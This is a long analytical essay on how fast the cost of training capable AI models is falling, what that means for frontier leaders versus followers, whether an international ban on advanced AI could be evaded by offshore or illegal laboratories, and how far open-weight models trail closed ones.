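The rates for individual score levels ranged from 2 to 30,000 times a year because each line is based on only a few models. The rates also depend heavily on the starting point. When Scher included models with less reliable compute estimates, the first to score 65 was Grok 4, in July 2025. DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp reached the same level twelve weeks later with 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a hundredth of Grok 4's compute. Training methods did not improve a hundredfold in those twelve weeks. Grok 4 was an inefficient model, and the comparison leaves out closed models whose developers have never disclosed their compute.

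One reader objected that two other models with heavy compute, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had inflated Scher's main result. Scher removed them and got 16-fold and 44-fold. The reader withdrew that objection but still thought the figures were too high, partly because developers tune newer models more closely to benchmarks. Reasoning models also score well for their training compute because they use more compute to answer each question. Scher and the reader agreed that threefold a year is too low for catching up. Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

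### Why the estimates differ

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models to isolate what a developer gains from its own compute. Scher included them because a developer that is catching up will use any stronger model it can get. Such a developer also knows that the goal is attainable, which the pioneer did not. Scher's rate is therefore more relevant to an outsider who wants last year's capability, but much less informative about one who wants to lead.

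Agreement between estimates can be misleading too. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three well-known estimates of algorithmic progress, all three- to fourfold a year, and argues that they match only by coincidence, since two concern the cost of training models and the third concerns the cost of running them. The third comes from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025), which found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Gundlach and colleagues then looked only at open models, to control for the effects of competition on prices, and divided out the improvement in hardware. This left a gain of about threefold a year from better methods.

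A model that takes less compute to train can cost more to run. Scher compares two models that the Chinese company Alibaba released seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B, took about a tenth as much compute to train as Qwen2.5-72B and outperforms it, but it is more expensive to use because it produces many more words of reasoning before it answers.

Researchers also disagree about where the gains come from, which affects who can benefit from them. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) used small-scale tests to compare changes in model design since GPT-2 with changes in public training data since 2019. Taken at face value, their result suggests that better data accounted for most of the progress in the years to 2024. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, takes a similar view but sees signs that methods, including reinforcement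 learning and DeepSeek's MLA, have begun to contribute more.

Progress in data helps outsiders when the data is public. Anyone can download UltraFineWeb, the 2025 collection in Patel and Han's comparison, which was filtered with far more sophisticated methods than earlier collections were. But the most valuable data may not be public. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including simulated environments for training models on tasks.

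How much better methods help also depends on the size of the training run. In the latest version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the MIT FutureTech team cut its estimate of the total efficiency gain by 2023 roughly in half, to 3,360-fold, but still attributes most of it to methods whose benefits grow with scale. For a run of only 10^16 FLOP, the team calculates that a decade of better methods may have brought a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain it would expect from hardware.

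This disadvantages hobbyists more than companies. A run that costs $5 million today uses nearly 3 × 10^24 FLOP, about 200 times the compute at which the team calculated its total, so a developer training at that scale should get most of the benefit. But scale-dependence should still slow the fall in the cost of a fixed capability, because each new method of this kind saves less as the required run gets smaller.

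### The falling price of a $100 million capability

Multiplying the two trends gives the cost of repeating a past result:

cost after t years = cost today ÷ (h × m)^t

In this formula, h is the yearly gain from hardware and m is the yearly gain from methods. The table starts from a final training run that costs $100 million today and assumes that hardware improves by 49 per cent a year (h = 1.49). The last column shows how long a developer with $5 million would have to wait.

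| Yearly gain from methods | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Wait until $5 million is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $67 million | $45 million | $30 million | 7.5 years |
| 3× | $22 million | $5 million | $1.1 million | 2 years |
| 6× | $11 million | $1.3 million | $140,000 | 16 months |
| 16× | $4.2 million | $180,000 | $7,400 | 11 months |
| 60× | $1.1 million | $13,000 | $140 | 8 months |

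The most extreme figures, such as a $100 million model costing $140 in three years, are too implausible to treat as forecasts. They are a good reason not to extend Scher's rates far beyond the short periods in which he measured them. The first-year column is more credible. A developer might well cut the cost sharply once by distilling a stronger model, but it couldn't make the same saving every year.

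Past training costs give some support to the slower rates. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the start-up Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. The 3× row, the most cautious of the three estimates, implies a twentyfold fall over two years, so costs in this case fell more slowly than any of the estimates imply.

These sums are small even for laboratories with little compute. A $5 million run would cost less than MiniMax spends on research compute in two weeks. However, the table excludes the cost of the experiments needed to prepare the run.

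### The frontier on a gaming card

Running a capable model has also become much cheaper. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token (a word or part of a word) at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Some strong models can now run without a data centre.

In August 2025, Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI compared the best closed models with open-weight models small enough to run on a single top-of-the-range gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost less than $2,500. The small models matched the best closed models from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a July 2025 version of Qwen3-30B scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index, while OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, scored 52.

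Somala and Emberson warn that developers are more likely to optimise small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in ordinary use may be longer. Epoch AI's list of its research on open models showed no newer edition of the comparison as of late October 2026. The range of 6 to 12 months therefore describes mid-2025, and the gap may have changed since.

The comparison also concerns who can use a capability, not who can create it. The owner of a gaming card depends on someone else to train and publish the model, and many of the small models came from large companies such as Alibaba, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Training remains far beyond a single machine, since one H100 would need about 320 years to repeat the training of DeepSeek's V3.

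### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

DeepSeek's V3 is the most famous example of cheap training. The company released it in December 2024 and put the cost of the final training run at $5.6 million. A month later it released R1, which it built by training V3 further. Epoch AI describes R1 as rivalling OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

The $5.6 million figure is plausible for what it covers. At $2 per chip-hour, it pays for 2.8 million chip-hours, which at 30 per cent utilisation is enough for about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI's separate estimate for R1 is only slightly higher.

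But the figure doesn't include the research before the final run, the researchers' salaries, or the further training that turned V3 into R1. DeepSeek doesn't publish accounts, so outsiders can only guess at the full cost. At MiniMax, Z.ai and OpenAI, final runs accounted for about 10 to 23 per cent of spending on research compute. If DeepSeek's share was similar, the research compute behind V3 cost $25 million to $60 million in total. That is five to ten times the original figure, but at most about 1 per cent of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024.

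V3 also departed less from earlier trends than its reception suggested. GPT-4, which OpenAI released 21 months earlier, took about seven times as much compute. A sevenfold reduction over 21 months is about threefold a year, in line with the lowest of the three estimates. The true efficiency gain was larger, because V3 was the better model. Prices followed a similar pattern. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million, which would fall to about $7 million after 21 months at the rates in the table's 3× row.

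R1 is harder to explain by the trend. In the four months between o1 and R1, methods improving threefold a year would cut the compute needed by a factor of only 1.4, and even Scher's 60-fold rate would cut it by a factor of 4. Neither explains the estimated tenfold difference in training compute, though that estimate is shaky and the real delay was probably longer than four months. Ho finds R1's arrival less surprising if methods improve several times a year, especially if DeepSeek relied heavily on distillation. V3 is therefore better evidence than R1 that costs fall steadily, but R1 shows that a follower can sometimes copy a new idea quickly.

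DeepSeek kept improving without larger training runs. V3.2-Exp used about as much compute as R1 had eight months earlier but reached the level of Grok 4.

### The leaders get the savings too

The main reply to the case from falling costs is that better methods help developers with the largest budgets as well as those with the smallest. Pilz and colleagues set this out in a simple model. Hardware turns an investment i into a number of operations, f_h(i), and methods turn those operations into performance, f_a(f_h(i)). As both improve, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A given sum of money also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect.

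Suppose no developer can yet train a model with some useful ability. As efficiency improves, the largest investor can do it first, then a medium-sized company, and eventually a research group or an individual. Each new ability spreads in this order, so by the time an individual can train a model with one, the largest investor has others that nobody else can afford.

Each developer's spending stays constant in this basic model, but in practice the leaders raise theirs quickly, which widens the gap. Everyone in the model also has the same methods, whereas the leaders have become more secretive about theirs. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and training in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023.

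The estimates in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* allow a rough calculation of how much falling costs help an outsider keep up. With training compute held constant, better methods raised capability by about 0.3 units a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. Cheaper hardware adds another 0.07 (0.168 × ln 1.49) for a developer whose spending is constant. The frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, so such a developer improves about two-thirds as fast as the leaders and falls another four months behind every year.

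Falling costs keep an outsider close only if its budget also grows about as fast as the leaders' budgets. If a small budget grows at that rate, the outsider's lag stays roughly constant, and the lag can be quite short because it depends only on the logarithm of the compute gap.

### When a fixed capability is enough

The performance effect protects the leaders only as long as better performance is worth having. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so spending more on that task now improves accuracy very little. Performance can also have a practical ceiling, as with a voice-controlled device that has to recognise only a fixed list of commands and gains nothing from a larger vocabulary. Once the leaders approach such a ceiling, the access effect continues and lets everyone else catch up. Steeply diminishing returns would have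 a similar effect even without a ceiling.

Ho and colleagues found no sign that general capability was flattening in data up to late 2025. They found that progress at the frontier had roughly doubled in pace around April 2024, although in tests their method often detected accelerations that were not there. The reply therefore still applies in full to a laboratory that wants to lead in general capability, but one that wants to sell translation or document search may already have a good enough model, or be able to train one cheaply next year.

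Even then, the leaders may keep the market. A company that arrives first can build its model into products that customers find hard to leave, as Google has done with its search engine and office software. Pilz and colleagues also expect leaders to keep dominating direct contests, such as financial trading or litigation, where the side with a slightly better model can win most of the rewards.

For dangerous capabilities, whether a model can do the task usually matters more than how it ranks against other models. A criminal can break into computers with a model that is good enough for the job, even if better ones exist. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. It succeeded for six releases, at about $1,000 each. An attacker does not have to train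 a model, because Z.ai has published the weights.

The leaders' better models can help with defence, for instance by finding and repairing software weaknesses before weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues doubt that this works everywhere. In biology, even a very capable model might fail to find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. Specialised biological models can also be cheap to train. By their figures, Google DeepMind's first AlphaFold took only about 10^20 FLOP, which costs less than $200 in rented chips today.

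The leaders' head start still gives governments and companies time to prepare, and Pilz and colleagues want them to use that time to test new models for dangerous abilities and build defences. How much time they have depends on how fast methods improve, which is disputed. A dangerous capability that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in about three years if methods improve threefold a year, but in about 17 months at Scher's median rate.

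## Whether forbidden development could go underground

As training gets cheaper, a government worried about dangerous models may find that supervising a few large companies is not enough. Some politicians want to ban the most advanced training. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator sets safety rules. Sanders is the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The bill would also direct the United States to seek international agreements against building superintelligent AI anywhere, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

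Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence by capability, covering any AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, that someone could easily modify to do so, or that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Inspectors can't observe a capability before the model exists, so in practice a ban would probably have to limit chips or training compute. That limit would need to fall as methods improved.

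No country has yet enforced a ban of this kind on AI, so predictions about what would happen rely on comparisons with other activities that governments have banned or heavily regulated.

### Moving to another country

In *AI pause will likely backfire*, a September 2023 essay, the AI researcher Nora Belrose says she thinks a worldwide agreement to pause AI development is very unlikely, because each government could gain so much economically and militarily by refusing to sign or by cheating. If only the United States and some of its allies paused, she expects that the researchers who care least about safety would go to work for laboratories in other countries, where governments would encourage investment in AI to get ahead while they could. She also expects illegal laboratories to appear inside the countries that had paused, and thinks they would probably take less care than legal ones. Belrose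 grants that some of these predictions are likely to be wrong.

Nussbaum (2023), in *Offshore*, expects AI companies to seek out lenient jurisdictions, as capital does with tax havens. Tax havens have survived repeated international efforts to close them because a country that sets low taxes attracts capital from all the others. He also points to shipping, where owners register vessels in Panama and Liberia to avoid stricter rules elsewhere. He argues that if governments struggle to regulate ships, which are enormous and easy to track, they will find software even harder to regulate.

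The comparison with shipping fits the sale of AI services better than it fits frontier training. A ship can sail the same routes under any flag, but a frontier training run needs a site with a large power supply and many chips. A few American companies own most of the world's AI chips, and American export law limits who can buy the best ones. A small country that welcomed banned laboratories would still need chips to attract them. Work on smaller models could move much more easily, and Nussbaum expects models to need fewer resources as they spread.

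Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argues more narrowly in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that bans on open models above a certain training-compute threshold would be impossible to implement. Training a model near but not at the frontier costs little compared with deploying AI at scale. If the United States banned such models, Lambert expects that another country would eventually train and publish them, and that Americans would end up using them with less oversight.

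The cost of training supports Lambert's argument. The main stage of training for Moonshot's Kimi K3 would cost about $45 million in rented chips, based on Cunningham's estimate of its compute. Many governments could afford the total even if the experiments beforehand cost ten times as much. Lambert's argument also requires only one willing country. But it concerns models that trail the frontier, and it doesn't establish whether another country would build what the leading American developers would have built next.

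The lag that researchers measure today, while the leaders are still moving, is weak evidence of how fast a country outside a ban would advance on its own. Followers depend partly on copying the leaders, and after a ban they would gradually run out of things to copy. A laboratory 10 months behind could therefore take more than 10 months to catch up with leaders who had stopped, and it might not go on to overtake them.

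### Fields that regulation has stopped

One reason to expect a ban to work is that governments have slowed or stopped many technologies with ordinary laws. American nuclear power is the main example. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission began work in 1975, when many people saw nuclear power as the energy source of the future. No American reactor begun after 1978 entered service until 2023, and the country's nuclear capacity has been roughly flat since 1990. New plants remained legal, but tightening rules helped make them uneconomic. The rest of the economy kept growing, and enforcement did not require a police state.

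Innovation in an industry tends to concentrate in a few cities that have skilled people, capital, reliable laws and a prospect of profit. When regulation damages one of these clusters, it rarely reappears intact in a more permissive country. During the covid pandemic, looser rules let Russia and China approve vaccines before Western regulators did, but neither country became the centre of vaccine research, and Western companies produced the leading mRNA vaccines.

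Countries outside the leading clusters find it much easier to copy an existing technology than to invent one. They can see that it works, and they can often obtain the designs and hire skilled people. Nuclear weapons have spread this way. Fewer countries have built them than could have, and the newer nuclear states have mostly reproduced capabilities that the United States and the Soviet Union had in the 1940s and 1950s. If AI follows this pattern, a law that stops the pioneers will achieve more than one that tries to contain a capability that already exists.

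These examples are less reassuring when considered individually. France, South Korea and China continued to build nuclear reactors, so American rules did not end construction worldwide. In the United States, slower growth in electricity demand and high interest rates also discouraged new plants. A country that gives up nuclear power can burn gas instead, but better AI may have no close substitute. The vaccine episode concerned the speed of approval rather than a ban on research, and it was too brief to show whether an industry would move. Looking for technologies that governments have stopped also tends to leave out the ones they failed to stop.

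The value of the forbidden technology may matter most. Belrose thinks the international ban on chemical weapons is a poor guide because advanced AI would be far more useful, both in war and in the economy. One could reply that policymakers can't tell the AI industry's promises from the hype about other technologies, so they may not feel they are giving up much. This reply is less plausible now than it was in 2023, since the largest technology companies have rapidly increased their spending on AI.

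AI research is also easier to do remotely than most research, and people can send a finished model across a border as a file. But only a few companies make the best chips and the equipment for producing them, so a small number of governments could restrict frontier training if they agreed to. The comparison with nuclear power works best for the largest training runs, which need conspicuous and expensive sites, and becomes less useful if training gets cheap enough to do without such sites.

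### How falling costs wear down a ban

A pause can last much longer than its supporters intend. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended its oldest reactors for three months and then decided to phase out nuclear power altogether. An AI pause might be just as hard to lift, because nobody can yet prove that an advanced model is safe. If the pause lasted for decades, falling training costs would become the main threat to it.

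Suppose a government makes training ten times as expensive by restricting the supply of chips. If price-performance continued to improve by 49 per cent a year, better chips alone would cancel the increase in just under six years. If methods also improved threefold a year, the two together would cancel it in about 18 months. A limit on hardware therefore causes only a temporary delay unless research into chips or methods slows down too.

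This process might eventually make training a human-level system very cheap. A common rough estimate is that a computer would need about 10^15 operations a second to match the human brain. Thirty years of learning at that rate comes to about 10^24 operations, which cost less than $2 million in rented chips today. If developers ever found methods that efficient, thousands of organisations could train such a system, and a government would have to monitor ordinary computing to stop them. Belrose fears that the global institutions needed for enforcement would create a serious risk of permanent tyranny. However, the brain estimate is not a forecast, because nobody knows how to train an AI as efficiently as a person learns, and people are born with abilities that evolution took millions of years to produce.

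Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute share the concern about efficiency but draw the opposite conclusion. In *Why a research ban?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that research into more efficient methods should also be illegal. A single 2017 paper introduced the Transformer, which made today's language models practical on specialised commercial chips. Another advance of that size might let people train powerful AI on consumer hardware, which would make a ban more intrusive and quicker to fail.

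Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no law can stop scientists from thinking, and that some might form underground networks to share results. They still expect a ban on publishing new algorithms to deter perhaps 99.9 per cent of people and nearly all corporations. Police and intelligence agencies would deal with the rest, whose research would also receive far less academic funding than AI research does now.

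The 99.9 per cent figure is a guess, but there are good reasons to expect a large slowdown. Companies now spend billions of dollars a year looking for better methods, and a ban would stop most of that spending. Researchers with only small machines would also struggle to discover or test methods whose benefits grow with scale. The threefold yearly improvement would probably not continue, so the 18-month figure is too short for a ban that covered research. But someone could still make an important discovery, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't know whether AI that can build smarter AI is one breakthrough away or five.

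### Why illegal businesses stay small

How much a few determined lawbreakers could achieve depends partly on how illegality affects a business. The economist Peter Reuter addressed this in *The Organization of Illegal Markets*, published by the National Institute of Justice in 1985. He and Jonathan Rubinstein had studied illegal lotteries, bookmaking and loansharking in New York in the mid-1970s. They found many small and often short-lived businesses, although American officials had long claimed that a single criminal group controlled such markets in many cities. One group of bookmakers tried to fix prices and failed because it could not identify and coerce all its competitors.

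Reuter attributes this pattern to three direct effects of illegality. Courts won't enforce an illegal business's contracts, police can seize its assets, and everyone involved risks arrest. Together, these cut the business off from what allows legal companies to grow.

Credit may be the most important of them. A bank that lends to a legal company can read its audited accounts and take a legal claim on the equipment the loan pays for. An illegal business keeps few records, and no reputable auditor will check them. Its lender has no court to enforce a claim on the equipment, and could only be sure of getting it by taking it from the borrower. The business also has no legal existence apart from its owner, so if the owner dies or goes to prison, the lender may have nobody to collect from.

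The lack of reliable information also drives away the best borrowers. An owner who is careful and profitable can't prove it, so lenders charge everyone a rate that reflects the average risk. Careful owners find the rate too high and stop borrowing. The remaining borrowers are riskier, so lenders raise the rate again, and eventually only the riskiest may be left. Potential shareholders have a similar problem, because the manager can lie about the business's profits.

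An illegal business therefore has to grow mostly out of its own earnings. Reuter notes that this hardly restricts a heroin importer, who may double his capital with each successful deal. It is a much greater obstacle for a business with large initial costs and slower returns.

Unenforceable contracts make long-term cooperation difficult in other ways. Neither employers nor employees have much reason to invest in training when arrest could end the relationship at any time. An owner who wants to retire can't easily sell the business, because customers are loyal to the people they deal with and the buyer has no guarantee that those people will stay. Reuter concludes that an illegal business may be able to grow only during its founder's career, which prison often cuts short.

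The need for secrecy limits size most directly. Employees know enough to convict the owner, and the police usually offer leniency to people who inform on someone more important. Each additional employee increases the danger to everyone else, so the owner either keeps the staff small or pays them more. If every employee had a 1 per cent chance of informing each year, independently of the others, a team of 10 would have a 10 per cent chance of exposure in a year and a team of 100 would have a 63 per cent chance. Real risks are not independent, but a large organisation still needs much greater loyalty from each member than a small one does.

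Reuter claims only that illegality makes businesses smaller than their legal counterparts, and his theory does not predict how small. Later research largely supports this claim. *In the Shadow* (Beckert and Wehinger, 2011) reviews studies of many illegal markets and finds that most consist of networks rather than monopolies. It also suggests that illegal markets worldwide may together bring in more than a trillion dollars a year, although such estimates are unreliable. An illegal market can thus be enormous even when its businesses are small. But a frontier training run needs a huge number of chips working on the same model, so many small illegal laboratories would not match a large one unless they could train together.

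### What the risk of seizure costs

The effect of possible seizure is easy to calculate for a simple case. Suppose a computing cluster costs $1 billion and lasts five years, after which it is worth nothing. Its owner needs to earn 10 per cent a year on the money invested. The required yearly return is:

R = C × k ÷ (1 − (1 + k)^−n)

Here C is the cost of the cluster, n is its life in years, and k is the yearly rate of return the owner needs. For a legal owner k is 10 per cent, so the cluster must bring in about $264 million a year, after running costs, to recover its cost and give the owner that return.

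Now suppose the authorities have a 20 per cent chance each year of seizing the whole cluster. The owner then has only an 80 per cent chance of receiving next year's income, so each dollar invested must bring back 1.10 ÷ 0.80 = 1.375 dollars if the cluster survives. This raises k to 37.5 per cent and the required return to about $471 million a year, 78 per cent more than the legal owner needs.

| Yearly chance of seizure | Chance of keeping the cluster for five years | Required yearly return |
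|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | $264 million |
| 5% | 77% | $304 million |
| 10% | 59% | $351 million |
| 20% | 33% | $471 million |
| 40% | 8% | $876 million |

The calculation assumes that income arrives at the end of each year and stops when the authorities seize the cluster. It leaves out the higher wages an illegal employer must pay and the effect of scarce credit. If investors demanded 30 per cent a year, the required return at a 20 per cent risk of seizure would rise to $685 million.

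A billion dollars is also a small sum in this industry. To recover the cost of a $38 billion, one-gigawatt data centre on the same terms, a legal owner would need about $10 billion a year and an illegal one about $18 billion.

Illegal businesses sometimes recover such costs from their customers. Beckert and Wehinger note that heroin and cocaine would sell for a fraction of their present price in a legal market, and part of the difference compensates sellers for the risk of arrest and confiscation. Drug users pay the higher price because they have no legal alternative. But buyers who know that goods are stolen pay much less than the legal price, 14 to 38 per cent of it in one study they cite.

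A ban on frontier models would probably leave somewhat weaker models on the market. Most companies would have little reason to pay more for an illegal model and risk prosecution for using it. An illegal developer would need customers who wanted something no legal model would do, and it couldn't advertise to find them.

The odds are better for a developer who wants the model itself rather than income from selling it. At a 20 per cent yearly risk of seizure, a project has an 89 per cent chance of completing a six-month training run, and at 40 per cent it has a 77 per cent chance. Such a developer doesn't need five years of sales, so a risk that would ruin a business might not deter them. They would still need the money and the chips for the run.

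### Evidence from businesses outside the law

There is much more evidence on informal firms, which mostly produce legal goods but avoid registration, taxes or regulations. *Informality and Development* (La Porta and Shleifer, 2014) uses World Bank surveys to compare them with registered firms in poor countries. The average registered firm employs 126 people and the average informal firm 4. Informal firms produce only about 20 per cent as much value per worker, and their workforces grow half as fast. *The Unofficial Economy and Economic Development* (Shleifer and La Porta, 2008) found that informal firms were very unproductive even compared with small registered firms, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

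Informal firms report access to finance as an obstacle more often than any other, and in surveys of ten countries three-quarters of respondents expected their access to improve if they registered. This agrees with Reuter's view that businesses outside the law have trouble raising money. But La Porta and Shleifer doubt that registration would solve the problem. Banks may refuse to lend because the owners lack the skills to run a larger business or keep proper accounts. Only 7 per cent of informal firms' managers have a college degree, compared with 76 per cent at registered firms.

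An experiment in Sri Lanka supports their doubts. Researchers paid informal firms to register and followed them for up to 31 months. The firms that registered earned higher profits, but mostly because a few grew a great deal. Illegality was probably not what had kept most informal firms small.

Informal firms, which account for up to half of economic activity in poor countries, can survive outside the law for a long time without growing. Much of the reason they don't grow may be who runs them. An underground AI laboratory would have a highly educated staff, so the low productivity of informal workshops is a poor guide to what it could achieve. It would also have to hide from much more determined authorities, whereas many governments tolerate informal firms.

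### From bookmaking to model training

The trades that Reuter studied need little equipment. Even in the heroin trade, production may account for only a hundredth of the final price. Most of the rest pays people who risk arrest to distribute the drug. Reuter observes that a trade with more fixed capital would suffer more from the threat of seizure. Frontier training is about as capital-intensive as any business, so his theory suggests that a ban would shrink AI laboratories more than the ban on bookmaking shrank bookmakers.

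Bookmakers also lost little efficiency by staying small, whereas a laboratory that has to stay small gives up the main source of its models' capability. It would have little compute for experiments and would struggle to recruit the hundreds of specialists a large developer employs, since every recruit adds to the risk of exposure.

But a small laboratory can eventually repeat an old result. Suppose a ban halts legal development, and an underground laboratory has a hundredth of the training compute used for the last frontier model. If its budget stays constant and chips and methods improve at the rates assumed earlier, it will match that model in about three years. If only chips improve, it will need 11 to 12 years. A hundredth of Grok 4's training compute costs about $9 million in rented chips, so even a modestly funded project might be able to afford the final training run.

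Reuter's theory and the argument from falling costs are therefore compatible. Illegality may keep laboratories small for as long as the ban lasts, while the size of laboratory needed to reach a given capability keeps shrinking. How fast it shrinks depends on whether people working illegally can improve methods themselves, or whether progress nearly stops once the large companies leave the field.

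Illegal laboratories that worked for profit would be the easiest to deter. Their investors could make money elsewhere at less risk, and their researchers could take legal jobs. People with ideological motives would be harder to deter. Yudkowsky and Soares note that some people in the AI industry openly say humanity should die to AIs, and suspect that these people might continue whatever anyone else said. Shared conviction might make them less likely to inform on one another, but they would still need a frontier-scale cluster.

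### Governments and the companies they protect

Most of Reuter's constraints don't apply when the developer is a government. It can pay for a cluster from taxes without showing accounts to a lender. It can enforce its own agreements with suppliers and staff, its police won't seize its equipment, and it can make it a crime to disclose the project. A change of director doesn't end the programme, so the work can continue for decades.

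Weapons programmes show that governments can use these advantages to break treaties on a large scale. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and kept developing them in secret. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite its poverty and strong international opposition. Both governments wanted the weapons themselves and did not need them to earn a profit.

A private company can gain similar protection from a government that wants it to succeed. Reuter allowed for such an exception where a single police agency had uncontested authority. Corrupt officers could then suppress a favoured criminal's competitors and leave him with a monopoly, as seems to have happened with bookmaking in Miami before 1950. If several independent agencies enforced the law, none could offer reliable protection. Beckert and Wehinger also describe cases where state agencies control or even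 monopolise an illegal market.

Applied to AI, this suggests that the greatest danger to an international ban would come from a government that protected a laboratory from its own police. The laboratory could borrow, recruit and grow almost like a legal one. Foreign governments might still deny it chips or sanction its owners. If the laboratory had no advanced chip supply of its own, that pressure might matter more than any help from its own government.

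Even so, the history of covert programmes suggests that followers copy more than they innovate. North Korea built nuclear weapons after other countries already had. The Soviet biological weapons programme did original research, but it belonged to a superpower with a large scientific establishment. A poor or isolated government might therefore match the most capable models that were built legally without going much beyond them. China is different because its companies already train models close to the best released ones.

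Secrecy also hinders governments. A programme that can't publish or recruit openly will learn less from researchers elsewhere, and the more people it employs, the more likely one of them is to reveal it. But a government can offer its employees secure careers and punish disclosure severely, so it can risk employing many more people than the criminals Reuter described could.

### Models that already exist

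All these obstacles apply to training a new model. Someone who steals a finished model, or downloads one that its developer has published, avoids the cost of the training run and the years of research before it. The thief doesn't need outside credit or a large staff of specialists.

People can copy a trained AI model at almost no cost and use it indefinitely, so seizing the cluster that trained it achieves little once copies are in circulation. This is a major difference from the drug trade, where closing a laboratory reduces the supply because customers use up drugs and suppliers have to keep producing them. Illegal use of AI could therefore become common even if nobody ever carried out an illegal frontier training run.

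Beckert and Wehinger describe counterfeiters as profiting from the value that legal companies create through design and marketing. Users of stolen or published models would rely on legal developers in a similar way, though a copied model would work exactly as well as the original. But they could only copy models that someone had already trained. If legal training stopped, illegal users would be left with the best models stolen or published before the ban and whatever small teams could add to them.

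Those models would also become more useful over time. As hardware improves, users can have the same model generate many answers, compare them and check its work. Belrose expects this to keep raising performance even if nobody trains a new model. She calculates that if price-performance doubles every two and a half years, hardware would make AI systems 16 times faster after ten years and 256 times faster after twenty.

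Running a large model still takes expensive equipment, and a user who needs many copies would have some of the same problems as an illegal developer. But capable small models already run on a gaming graphics card, and a ban on training would not remove copies that people had downloaded.

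## How far behind open models are

Measurements made in 2026 put the best open-weight models two to ten months behind the best closed ones, and much of that range comes from the choice of test. Open models look closest on well-known public benchmarks and furthest behind on tests whose questions their developers haven't seen. These figures cover open models from any developer. Meta, which can afford a frontier training run, had the best open model in mid-2024. Since then, the best open model has mostly come from Chinese laboratories with far less hardware.

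### Months and points

Besides the lag in months, researchers measure the gap in points, which is the best closed model's score minus the best open model's score on the same day.

The two measures can move in opposite directions, as scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) that Epoch AI published in May 2026 show.

| | 1 December 2025 | 23 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Best open model | DeepSeek-V3.2, 146.5 | Kimi K2.6, 151.6 |
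| First closed model to pass that score | o3, April 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 |
| Lag | 7.5 months | 5 months |
| Best closed model | Gemini 3 Pro, 153.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 159.4 |
| Gap in points | 7.0 | 7.8 |

Open models' lag behind closed models shrank considerably in months that winter but grew slightly in points. The gap was only 6.1 points the day before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April. That release did not change the lag in months, which depends on when closed models passed the open model's level, not on how far they have gone since. Small differences in points also mean little, since Epoch AI's interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159.

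The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so researchers who measure it only on release days get a shorter figure. The lag measures how long ago closed models reached the level of today's open models. Researchers can't yet know how long open models will take to match today's best closed model.

### Epoch AI's estimates

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open models had lagged behind the frontier by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap was 7 points. For January to late May 2026, it found an average lag of four months and an average gap of 8 points.

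The increase in the estimated lag is too small to show that open models are falling further behind. The 2026 estimate of four months is well inside the 2025 estimate's interval. Epoch AI also changed its method between the two estimates, from averaging the lag over score levels to averaging it over days.

In both estimates, an open model has caught up if its score is not significantly lower than the closed model's. For the 2026 figure, Epoch AI recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of them. This rule is lenient, and requiring the open model's central score to be higher would make the average lag six months.

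The 8-point gap doesn't depend on this rule. The frontier gains 14 points a year, so it takes about seven months to gain 8. Epoch AI compares the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Six months, the stricter figure, is therefore probably a fairer summary of these data than four.

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that open models were about a year behind. It based this estimate on individual benchmarks, and a comparison it updated in February 2025 still used two of them. In that comparison, OpenAI's o1 beat Phi-4, then the best downloadable model, by 20 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by 29 on the competition problems of MATH Level 5. A single benchmark covers a narrow range of ability and stops separating models once they all score near the top. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids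 both problems, so researchers can use it to follow progress over several years.

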